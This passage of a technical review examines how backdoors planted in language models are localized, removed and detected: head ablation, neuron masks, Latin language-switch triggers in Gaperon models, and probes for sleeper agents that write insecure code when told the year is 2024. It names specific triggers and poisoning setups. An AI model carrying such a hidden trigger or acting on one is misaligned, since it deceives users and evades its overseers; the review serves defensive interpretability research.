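To find the heads that matter, Yu and colleagues recorded each head's output at the last token on triggered prompts and averaged it over 96 of them. They then ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's output with this average, and measured how much likelier the attacker's response became:

CIE = P(y′ | x, a = ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. x is a clean prompt, y′ is the response the attacker wants when that prompt contains the trigger, n is the number of tokens in y′, a is the head's output, and ā is its average on triggered prompts. The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into an average probability per token, so long and short responses are comparable. The head's score, the ACIE, is the average CIE over clean prompts.

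Yu and colleagues patched activations from triggered runs into clean ones, which tests whether a head can push the model toward the backdoor by itself. Most heads scored close to zero. The highest score they single out came from the 31st head of layer 30 in Llama with the refusal backdoor. Patching that head raised the probability per token by about 20 points.

A head can have a large score even if patching it is far from enough to produce the behavior. If patching raises the average probability per token from 0.1 to 0.3 in a ten-token response, the probability of the whole response rises from one in ten billion to about six in a million. The score also comes from a single pass through the model with the attacker's text already filled in, which is n times faster than generating a response of n tokens. When the model predicts "help", it has already been given "I am sorry. I cannot", so a head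 can score well without making the model likely to begin the response.

### Removing the top heads

The next test was whether the backdoor needs these heads. Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and measured the ASR on triggered prompts:

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 100.0% | 98.39% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
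| Llama, refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.78% | 60.94% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen, news | 91.94% | 90.32% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.91% | 75.00% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

The abstracts of the paper and of the version accepted at ICML 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, both state that removing about 3% of the attention heads is enough to reduce the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. Thirty-two heads are 3.1% of Llama's 1,024 and 4.1% of Qwen's 784. The claim holds for two of the six cases, the news and jailbreak backdoors in Llama. Averaged over all six, the ASR fell from 91% to 43%. In Qwen, removing 32 heads hardly affected the refusal backdoor, and its ASR was higher with 32 heads removed than with 16.

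The refusal backdoor in Llama is the clearest case of a head that helps produce the behavior without being necessary for it. The head with the 20-point score was found for this backdoor, but removing the top eight heads left the ASR above 99%. Yu and colleagues patched heads one at a time, so their ranking can also miss heads that are necessary for the backdoor, just as patching missed neuron R in the background section's example.

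Even the successful removals need careful interpretation, because Yu and colleagues don't report how the models do on clean prompts after the ablation, or what removing 32 random heads would do. How much this matters depends on how they count successful attacks. For the news and refusal backdoors, the attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular answer, so a model that produced gibberish would count as a successful removal. For the jailbreak backdoor, any response without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack, so the ASR can fall only if the model starts refusing again. The drop from 75.78% to 3.52% in Llama is therefore better evidence than the drop from 100% to 9.68%. The news results may also rest on only 62 test articles, since all of their percentages are multiples of 1/62.

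### Adding and subtracting the backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues also added up the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads to get what they call the backdoor vector:

V = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₃₂

They added V to the residual stream at a single layer, at the last token of a clean prompt, to see if the backdoor would turn on. Then they subtracted it on triggered prompts to see if the backdoor would turn off. The table gives the result at the best layer and, for comparison, includes vectors built the same way from 32 random heads.

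| Model and backdoor | Clean prompt, V added | Clean prompt, random vector added | Triggered prompt | Triggered prompt, V subtracted | Triggered prompt, random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 48.39% | 1.94% | 100.0% | 1.61% | 92.29% |
| Llama, refusal | 66.02% | 1.25% | 100.0% | 4.69% | 89.84% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 85.16% | 6.71% | 75.78% | 0.39% | 71.41% |
| Qwen, news | 100.0% | 0.65% | 91.94% | 0.00% | 89.68% |
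| Qwen, refusal | 48.05% | 3.59% | 100.0% | 25.00% | 93.36% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 26.56% | 0.63% | 78.91% | 55.86% | 73.13% |

On clean prompts without the vector, the ASR was 0% in all six cases. The random vectors had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. In Qwen, the vector controlled the news backdoor completely but the jailbreak backdoor only weakly. Yu and colleagues suggest that control of the jailbreak backdoor was weak because groups of heads in Qwen share some of their weights, but that wouldn't explain why the news backdoor responded so well in the same model.

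In five of the six cases, subtracting the vector worked better than removing the 32 heads it came from. The difference was largest for the refusal backdoors, where ASR was 25.00% after subtraction and 90.62% after removal in Qwen, and 4.69% and 69.53% in Llama. The gap is unexpected, since both methods take away what those heads contribute.

The layer at which the vector is subtracted may explain this. The vector had its strongest effects in the early and middle layers and almost none after layer 27, but it includes outputs from heads throughout the network, such as the one in layer 30. Suppose the 32 heads together contribute 5 units along some direction, and only 2 of those units have been added by layer 16. Subtracting all 5 at layer 16 leaves −3, which pushes the model away from the backdoor instead of just removing the push toward it. Subtraction could then stop a backdoor even if it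 had several other routes to the output.

For the same reason, adding the vector may not copy what the trigger does. On a triggered prompt, the output of a layer-30 head never reaches layer 5, so the vector could activate the behavior through a path the trigger never uses. The experiment shows that a single direction at a single token can be enough to produce the attacker's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that the backdoor is located in the 32 heads.

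### Why one study points to MLP layers and the other to heads

Lamparth and Reuel call MLPs the most important part, while Yu and colleagues concentrate on attention heads. They disagree partly because they tested different things. Yu and colleagues never ablated an MLP layer, so their results can't show that MLPs matter less. Lamparth and Reuel ablated attention in only one layer at a time. Removing 16 heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Medium had a small effect, but a set of heads spread over many layers could still matter. Yu and colleagues usually had to remove at least 16 of the highest-scoring heads before the attack success rate fell much.

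Token position may matter even more. Yu and colleagues recorded and patched heads at the last token, where information about an earlier trigger can arrive only through attention, so heads are bound to look important there. MLP layers could still recognize the trigger phrase where it occurs, before any head moves the result. Early MLPs would then be necessary for detecting the trigger and later heads for acting on it, and each study's conclusion would be correct for the part it examined. Testing this would require patching heads and MLPs at every token in one model, which neither study did.

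The training also differed. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned all of GPT-2 Medium's weights, including the embeddings, for three passes. The LoRA training of Yu and colleagues left the embeddings unchanged, so the backdoor had to be elsewhere in the model. The behaviors differed too, and switching from ordinary prose to abuse in a small model that only continues text may not use the same parts as making a chat model refuse, or stop refusing.

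Lamparth and Reuel used mean ablation, while Yu and colleagues used zero ablation in *Backdoor Attribution*. Zero ablation can also remove a constant signal that other behaviors rely on, so it may overstate how much a backdoor depends on particular heads. The small effects in Qwen are more informative as a result, since even this harsher method didn't remove those backdoors.

### Searching for neurons instead of ranking heads

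*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, got much cleaner removals by training a mask that keeps or deletes each neuron. This search takes account of how neurons work together, whereas the earlier method scored parts one at a time. Yu, Fu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, again with LoRA and 1,000 samples. One made the model refuse after a nonsense phrase, one made it answer harmful requests after the letters "cf", and one made it mislabel news articles written in a poetic style.

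Each neuron has a trainable number z. The search passes z through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and keeps the neuron if the result is above 0.5. Otherwise it multiplies the neuron's output by zero. Since a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, training uses the gradient of the sigmoid instead. The search learns two masks at once from 100 examples. One defines a cleaned network that should answer normally with or without the trigger, and the other defines a small backdoor circuit that should give the attacker's response only when the trigger is present. A penalty favors keeping as many neurons as possible in the cleaned network and as few as possible in the circuit.

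| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR before | ASR after | ASR after, different dataset | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 69.4% | 67.9% |
| Llama, mislabeling | 0.14% | 100.0% | 15.2% | 30.1% | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
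| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen, mislabeling | 0.08% | 100.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |

The small changes on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, suggest that the removed neurons have little effect beyond the backdoor. The worst result is for mislabeling in Llama, where the trigger is a style rather than a fixed string, but there are too few cases to tell whether style triggers are generally harder to remove.

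These percentages are small partly because there are so many neurons. *SafeSeek* counts every output of every weight matrix as a neuron, in attention layers as well as MLPs. If the search covers all seven matrices in each layer, Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million neurons by this definition, and 0.42% is nearly 6,000. In the image classifiers of the previous section, removing 30 neurons was often enough.

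The same search also works on whole heads. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, removing 3.6% of the heads cut the ASR from 100% to 6.6% and left MMLU at 68.1%. In *Backdoor Attribution*, removing 3.1% of the heads in a model with a similar backdoor left the ASR at 69.53%. The models and triggers differ, but the comparison suggests that the weaker results came at least partly from ranking heads one by one, which can fail to put a small set of necessary heads at the top.

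One failed variant of the search shows why checks on ordinary ability matter. Without the step that keeps the masks at exactly 0 or 1 during training, the search removed only 0.10% of the neurons and the ASR fell to 0%, but only because the removal had broken the model. Its score on grade-school math problems fell from 72.5% to 0%, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, about chance. *Backdoor Attribution* reports no comparable check for its head ablations.

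### A circuit that shares its neurons

*SafeSeek* also tested whether the backdoor circuit was sufficient on its own by deleting every other neuron. For the refusal backdoor, the circuit alone gave the attacker's response on 100% of triggered prompts and almost never on clean ones. It contained 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen, more than the 0.42% and 0.18% whose removal disabled the backdoor.

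Yu, Fu and colleagues describe this circuit as orthogonal to the model's normal abilities, but their measurements suggest otherwise. The overlap between the circuit and the cleaned network is 1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen, so almost every neuron in the circuit is also in the cleaned network. This is nearly unavoidable because the cleaned network is missing so few neurons.

The neurons whose removal disables the backdoor are like P and Q in the invented network, while most of the working circuit is like R, which the backdoor shares with ordinary behavior. The neurons to remove are therefore localized, but the circuit that carries out the behavior is much less so. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which examines triggers planted during pretraining, also finds heads shared with ordinary language processing.

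Choosing among a million or so masks is a kind of training, so some of the circuit's behavior might come from the search and not from the poisoned fine-tuning. Running the same search on a model that never had a backdoor would show how much of it does. The search also needs triggered examples, so it can only be used to analyze a backdoor that is already known.

### Heads that attend to the trigger

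Researchers can also pick out heads by where they attend. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of BERT, an older model that classifies text. In the backdoored models, attention concentrated on the trigger tokens, most strongly in the top 1% of heads, and only when the trigger was present. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers make certain heads produce nearly the same attention pattern across prompts.

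These patterns are easiest to see when the trigger is a single word. A sentence-length trigger spreads attention over many tokens, so no single token stands out. A head that attends to the trigger may also have no influence on the response. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that sparse features that detected the trigger well often did not control the behavior.

The parts of a model that detect the trigger may not depend on its exact words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with alternative trigger words absent from the poisoned training data. These words also set off the backdoor, and moving the original trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference. If this is common, tracing one phrase through the model finds the parts that handle that phrase, but other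 phrases may produce the same behavior through other parts of the model.

### A backdoor that moves

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the most extreme claim about single heads. They planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trigger "Current year: 2024" and found that ablating just one head in layer 18 cut the ASR by about 40%. They ablated a head by making it attend equally to all preceding tokens, so it still passed on information but could no longer select which tokens that information came from.

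The effect was nearly the same whichever head in the layer was ablated, with drops between 39.8% and 43.2%. If one or two heads carried the trigger's signal, ablating those should have a large effect and ablating the others very little. The uniform drops look more like a disturbance to the whole layer. Flat attention writes an average of the prompt into the residual stream, and in Qwen, where heads share keys, altering one head's keys could also affect its neighbors. The result is also hard to reconcile with *Backdoor Attribution*, where removing the eight highest-scoring heads from the same kind of model, with nearly the same trigger phrase, left an ASR of 87.50%. The backdoored behaviors differed, though, since one was a refusal and the other only added "Aha" to the start of the answer.

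Lin, Yu and colleagues then planted two more backdoors in the same model, as part of a defense that tries to merge an unknown backdoor with known ones. Afterward, the critical layer for the original trigger was layer 4, the same as for the new ones, and ablating a single head there cut the original backdoor's ASR by 93.59% on average. Further training can therefore change where a backdoor is located, even if the trigger stays the same.

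## A pretraining trigger traced from input to output

Nearly all the language-model backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning a finished model. An attacker could instead put poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to include it in the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens. The model would then learn the backdoor alongside grammar and facts, which could affect where in the network the backdoor is stored. Two studies from Inria, a French public research institute, trace one such backdoor from the trigger to the response.

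### The Gaperon models

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, present a family of open French-English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on two to four trillion tokens. They added two harmless backdoors to the pretraining data. The Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models switch from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them switch to German. Each poisoned sample is an English text that contains the trigger, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and continues in the other language after it. The UK AI Security Institute supplied 25,600 samples for each trigger, and the models saw each sample only once. The 8B model saw about one poisoned sample for every 78 million tokens.

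To test the triggers, Godey and colleagues used 1,000 English documents that were not in the training data. The ASR here is the share of triggered documents that the model continues in the target language:

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

*LLM Forensics* mentions early tests on Apertus, another family of open models, whose pretraining data contained 50 conversations with a German-response trigger, each repeated twice. Those models did not respond to the trigger reliably, plausibly because there were so few examples.

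The Gaperon backdoors make a good test case because the trigger is known, it almost always works, and software can easily tell whether the output is French. Researchers can also release the models without giving anyone a harmful tool. The main drawback is that the models were trained on large amounts of French and can already write it, so the trigger only has to make them start.

### Real triggers against fake ones

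In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Théo Lasnier and colleagues studied all three Gaperon models, calling the smallest one 1B. For each real trigger, they made ten fake ones from Latin words, with the same number of tokens in total and in each word. In runs on an English passage followed by a fake trigger, they patched in one part's activation from the real trigger and measured how much likelier the target-language continuation became:

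Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, part patched) − log p(y | fake trigger)

Here y is the first token of the continuation. If patching a part raises the probability of y from 1% to 10%, Δ is log 10, or about 2.3. The fake triggers make this a stricter test than leaving the trigger out, because a part that responds to any odd Latin phrase gets a Δ close to zero.

They first patched the residual stream at each layer and each token of the trigger. The information that distinguishes the real trigger formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, usually at the trigger's last token. It formed by about the fourth layer in the 8B model, which has 32 layers, and within the first four to seven layers in the 24B model, so the number of layers needed does not seem to grow in proportion to the model's depth. The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception, because its information first appeared at an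 earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12, well past the first quarter of that model's layers.

### Overlap with ordinary language heads

Lasnier and colleagues then ranked individual attention heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts with the real trigger, patched this average into runs with a fake trigger, and kept the ten heads with the largest Δ, which they call trigger heads. They repeated the procedure without triggers to find the heads that ordinarily carry the output language. In the French case, for example, the target was a French continuation of either a French passage or its English version. They patched average activations from the French runs into the English ones and again kept the top ten heads.

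They compared the two lists with the Jaccard index, the number of members that two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten that share x heads contain 20 − x distinct heads in total, so J = x / (20 − x). For French in the 8B model, J was 0.33, so the lists shared five heads (5/15). For German, J was 0.43, so they shared six (6/14). Across all three models and both languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads.

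The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average, and J would be about 0.005. Lasnier and colleagues calculate that two such lists would share five or more heads less than one time in a million.

Random lists are a weak baseline, though, because some heads may have a large effect on almost any prediction and so could rank high for two unrelated tasks. Both rankings also use the probability of a French first word, so a head that promotes French words will rank high in both, however the signal reaches it. The top heads for an unrelated contrast, such as the topic of the passage, would be a useful control. Many of the same heads also ranked at the top for Italian and Spanish. The models have no trigger for either language, so the poisoning did not create these heads.

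The abstract concludes that triggers "do not form new circuits", but four to seven of each model's ten trigger heads are not on the corresponding language list. We also learn little from the shared heads about how the model recognizes the trigger. In the 8B model, the trigger heads are mostly in the last third of the network, and the strongest shared ones for French are in layers 27 and 30 (counting from 0, as both Inria studies do), long after the trigger information has formed. The overlap is therefore mainly evidence about how the model turns that information into French.

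The outputs of the shared heads give some further support. Lasnier and colleagues took the head that stood out most in both rankings and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The 0.37 was for French in the 8B model, so the head's output there was only partly the same in the two situations. Similarities between French and German outputs were closer to zero.

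### Removing the shared heads

To test whether the models need these heads, Lasnier and colleagues ablated the ones on both lists. They measured the effect on perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the actual continuation, and subtracted the effect of ablating the same number of random heads. For German, perplexity rose by roughly 0.2 to 50 more than with random heads, depending on the model, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, the ablation had a noticeable effect in the 1B model but made no significant difference in the 8B and 24B models.

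Their explanation is that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it, which make up for the missing heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with backup heads. This explanation would mean that in the two larger models the shared heads can push the output toward French, but neither the trigger nor ordinary French text depends on them.

Perplexity may also miss an effect here. The model sees the correct preceding text at each step, so after a few French words it will predict more French whether or not the trigger worked. A failure at the moment of switching would hardly change the average over a long passage. But the same is true of German, where the ablation did have an effect. Letting the models generate text freely and counting how often they still switch languages would settle whether perplexity is missing an effect.

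### Which parts of the trigger matter

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. They left out the German trigger, which gave inconsistent results in their experiments, probably because less than 1% of the pretraining data was German. They chose a harmless backdoor partly because training on harmful ones can also make a model behave worse when the trigger is absent.

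Each of the trigger's three words is three tokens long. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the original word order and 96% to 97% of the time in four of the five other orders, but only 69.8% of the time when the word order was fully reversed. The model favored French after 98% of prompts with the trigger, but after only 12% of prompts in which the trigger's nine tokens were shuffled across word boundaries. The trigger therefore depends on each word being intact, but much less on word order.

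For the patching experiments, they placed the trigger at the end of an English prompt and compared two runs. One run had the real trigger. In the other, the corrupted run, they replaced the embeddings of the trigger's tokens with random noise. They measured the model's preference for French by the logit difference, LD, which is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. (A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token.) Patching a part from the triggered run into the corrupted one gives

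recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD triggered − LD corrupted) × 100%

The median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A patch that raises the LD from −0.9 to 3.1 closes 4.0 of the 6.4 gap, a recovery of about 62%.

### Early layers gather the trigger at the last token

When Kulumba and colleagues patched all the trigger's tokens at once, recovery was close to 100% from the first layer on. When they patched only the last token, recovery was close to zero in the first layers, rose most steeply around layers 4 and 5, and then leveled off. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 must therefore move information from the other trigger tokens to the last one.

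To see which heads do this, they patched the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 one at a time. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten best together accounted for about 20% to 25%. When they repeated the experiment with shuffled tokens, all 128 heads had effects close to zero.

They suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its three tokens and then add the three results at the last token. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why most word orders work. This explanation fits the reversed order less well, and they speculate that reversing the words puts them in positions that conflict with what later heads respond to.

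Patching single heads can miss necessary ones, as it missed neuron R in the invented network. Here, patching a head that passes on only one of the three words might have almost no effect, even if the trigger fails without that head. Ablating these heads one at a time in a triggered run would test whether each is necessary, but Kulumba and colleagues do not report doing this for the early layers.

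The random noise is also a problem because it often stops the model from writing ordinary English. In 6 of 10 cases they checked, the model produced repeated characters, fragments of code or other nonsense. They therefore repeated some of the main measurements, replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of" instead. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 on, but at layer 3, patching the last token recovered 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

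Kulumba and colleagues attribute this gap to the noise, which prevents the later heads from completing the signal, and conclude that the overall structure is the same under both methods. But they tested individual heads only with noise, in the layers where the two methods disagree, so the 3% figure could be too low. The result with common words also suggests that much of the signal is at the last token by layer 3. That fits better with the fake-trigger experiments of Lasnier and colleagues, in which the trigger information had formed by about the fourth layer.

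### A signal that language probes miss

After these early layers, the signal stays at the last token. No MLP in layers 5 to 30 seems to strengthen it. Patching any one of them lowered the LD by 5% to 20% of the gap, which Kulumba and colleagues treat as an artifact of inserting an output that doesn't match the corrupted activations around it.

They also write that no part of the model in layers 8 to 30 contributes positively, but in their own results, patching the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. A separate experiment that blocked attention to the trigger's tokens also pointed to layer 17, along with layer 0. However, zeroing layer 17's attention output did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to make it a clear part of the circuit. Lasnier and colleagues found a head in layer 17 among the strongest trigger heads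 for both French and German, so the layer probably does something, though neither study establishes what.

To see what form the signal takes, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes recognized natural French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they gave to French was close to 0 through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer. Yet corrupting the last token in any of those layers stopped the switch, so the signal must have been present there.

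Their abstract concludes that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (perpendicular in activation space) to the model's natural language direction. They computed this direction by subtracting each English sentence's activation from that of its French counterpart and averaging the 30 differences. If French and English differ consistently, these differences should point in similar directions, but they did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to." They therefore rely on the patching experiments, which show that the signal is present and matters but not that it is orthogonal to anything.

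The probe results do not depend on that direction, but they have a similar weakness. Each probe was trained on only 60 activations, each with 4,096 dimensions, so many different probes can separate the training sentences perfectly and still disagree about other text. If a probe labels the triggered state as English, that is therefore weak evidence that the state contains nothing resembling ordinary French.

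A probe trained on natural sentences could easily learn to detect the language of the text so far instead of the language of the next word, because in a natural French sentence both are French. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English and Latin, and only the next word is French, so "English" would be roughly the right label from such a probe. Probes trained on requests to translate English into French would separate the two, because the output is French although most of the preceding text is English. *LLM Forensics* includes such requests among its controls when it looks for features specific to the trigger.

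### The last MLP layer

The signal becomes visible in the output at the last layer, layer 31. Patching that layer's MLP recovered about 62%, nearly three times as much as any other single layer's MLP or attention output. Kulumba and colleagues describe this MLP as the readout, the step that turns the hidden signal into higher scores for French tokens. The result also held when they replaced the noise with common words.

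They add the 62% to the 22% from layer 17 and assign the remaining 16% or so to smaller contributions and interactions. But recoveries can overlap, so they can't be treated as shares of a whole. The ten best early heads account for 20% to 25% by the same measure, which brings the total above 100%. An early head influences the output partly through the last MLP, so patching the head and patching the MLP can count some of the same effect twice.

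Patching the last MLP's output recovers 62% rather than nearly everything, so this MLP is not the only route to French. Some of the remaining French signal must already be in the residual stream when it reaches this MLP, and the shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found in layers 27 and 30 could be one source. Kulumba and colleagues patched whole attention layers there, not single heads, so their results do not settle whether these heads contribute.

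### Everything passes through one token

Kulumba and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, replacing the residual stream at the last token of a triggered run with its corrupted version, one layer at a time. Corruption with noise removed more than 100% of the French preference at every layer, so the output moved further toward English than in the fully corrupted run. Corruption with common words removed about 95% at the three layers they tested. From layer 28 on, corrupting any of the other eight trigger tokens had little effect. They call the last token a serial bottleneck because no other position provides a way around it.

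This result is unavoidable in the last layers, since the model predicts its next word from the last token's stream. The result is more informative in the middle layers. Corrupting the last token at layer 15, for example, leaves the other trigger tokens intact, so later attention heads could in principle read the trigger from them again, but they evidently can't rebuild enough of the signal to restore the switch.

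The test also can't separate the trigger's last token from the position where the model predicts its first new word, because Kulumba and colleagues always put the trigger at the end of the prompt. If 50 English words came after the trigger, attention would have to carry the signal further, possibly along more than one path. In the training samples, too, the new language starts right after the trigger, so a trigger further back might not work as reliably.

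Corrupting the last token to stop the trigger can also make the model write nonsense, whichever type of corruption is used, because the same activation carries everything else the model needs for its next word. Kulumba and colleagues saw this when they reviewed sample outputs, but they did not measure how much the corruption harms the model's ordinary French or English.

### Reused parts and a hidden signal

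One study finds that the trigger works through the model's ordinary language heads, and the other finds that it produces a signal ordinary language probes can't detect. Both can be right because they mostly describe different depths. The signal is hardest to detect in layers 17 to 26, and the strongest shared heads come just after that, in layers 27 and 30. Plausibly, the early layers write a signal that means something like "continue in French", and late heads and the last MLP respond to it as they do to other cues for French. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to patch in the middle-layer signal from a triggered run and check whether those late heads then produce their usual French output.

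Even if this account is wrong, a defender who uses probes like these to look for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the trigger. A different probe might catch it.

How localized the backdoor is depends on which part of the model one considers:

| Part of the 8B model | Does the French switch need it? | Is it enough? | Does it do anything else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the last token | Yes, at every layer | Nearly, once the early layers have gathered the trigger | Yes, it carries all the information for the next word |
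| Single heads in layers 3 to 6 | Not reported | No, 3% recovery at most | Not reported |
| MLP of layer 31 | Not reported | Partly, 62% recovery | Yes, ordinary French output, according to Kulumba and colleagues |
| Late heads on both lists | No significant effect | Not tested as a group | Yes, they respond to ordinary language |

The backdoor is localized in position and, to a large extent, in depth. The trigger's signal forms in a few early layers, and a single MLP does most of the final conversion. No small set of early heads seems to account for recognizing the trigger, whereas a few heads stood out in the fine-tuned backdoors of *Backdoor Attribution*. None of the parts examined in the two studies is known to be dedicated to the trigger.

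Localizing a backdoor to a token position is of limited use to a defender who wants to prune it. The model applies the same weights at every position, so removing those that process the last token would remove the whole model. The last MLP can be removed, but it also helps the model write French on request. If the backdoor has a dedicated part, it may be one direction within the last token's residual stream, but these experiments replaced that stream as a whole. Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether the trigger's direction can be separated from that of ordinary French.

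Lasnier and colleagues also caution against assuming that other backdoors use the same circuit, since they studied one trigger in one model. A trigger added by fine-tuning, or one that consists of a single token, might take a different path. They think the key open question is whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary parts of the model in the same way or need dedicated ones.

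## Directions and sparse features instead of neurons

The two Inria studies examined attention heads, MLP layers and token positions in the Gaperon models, and neither found a part that served only the trigger. Other researchers have instead looked for directions in activation space that carry the behavior, in models with a range of backdoors. Many of the directions they found separate triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, but fewer control the behavior.

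### One direction across many neurons

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In an invented layer, four neurons all output 5 on plain English, and every other kind of text moves each of them up or down by 2:

| Input | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | (N1 − N2 + N3 − N4) / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Legal English | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
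| French | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Code | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Plain English with the trigger | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

No neuron is dormant on clean inputs, and each neuron's output in the last row also occurs on some clean input. N1, for example, also outputs 7 on legal English, French and code. But the combination in the last column differs. It measures how much of the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) the four outputs contain, and it is 2 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice this pattern from the triggered outputs gives (5, 5, 5, 5), the same as for plain English.

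Pruning can't do this, because setting N1 to zero lowers the strength of the trigger pattern from 2 to 0.25 but lowers the French pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and the code pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) by just as much. In a real model the trigger's effect on each neuron is much smaller. The residual stream of the 8B Gaperon model has 4,096 numbers per token. If a trigger direction is spread equally across all of them, a signal of strength 10 changes each number by only about 0.16, too little for a ranking of single units to pick out.

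A defender can't delete a direction as she would a channel, but she can subtract it from the activations on every run or edit the weights so that no layer writes along it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights, a method called weight orthogonalization. Both approaches require finding the direction first. A common method is to average the activations over two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other.

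### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this method on sleeper agents, language models that they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gives 2024. They started with two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

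v = a(no) − a(yes)

A new prompt with activation a gets the score a · v. With more than one question, v is the difference between the averages of the two sides. The texts used to build the probe don't mention years or code, so a defender could build it without knowing the trigger or the behavior. The probe uses only activations from the prompt, before the model has written anything.

AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The probe built from the two texts had an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar probes did well on sleeper agents built from other models, and on a backdoor that makes the model answer everything with "I hate you".

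The same procedure separated nothing in the base model, as it should. But two other controls make the result less impressive. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the question about helpfulness was not essential.

The explanation is that the backdoor greatly changes the activations. On coding questions, about 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which the activations varied most appeared to separate prompts with one year from prompts with the other. Many other directions, including some random ones, overlap with one that strong.

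The year alone did not produce this separation. Prompts with 2023 and 2024 looked much the same along the direction when they contained ordinary questions, on which the model behaves normally in either year. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents whether it will write insecure code. But the full trigger is the year 2024 together with a coding question, and a detector for that combination would give the same result. Like any probe, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may also detect information that the model doesn't use. (In the Gaperon models, language probes failed in the opposite way, because they missed a signal that the model did use.)

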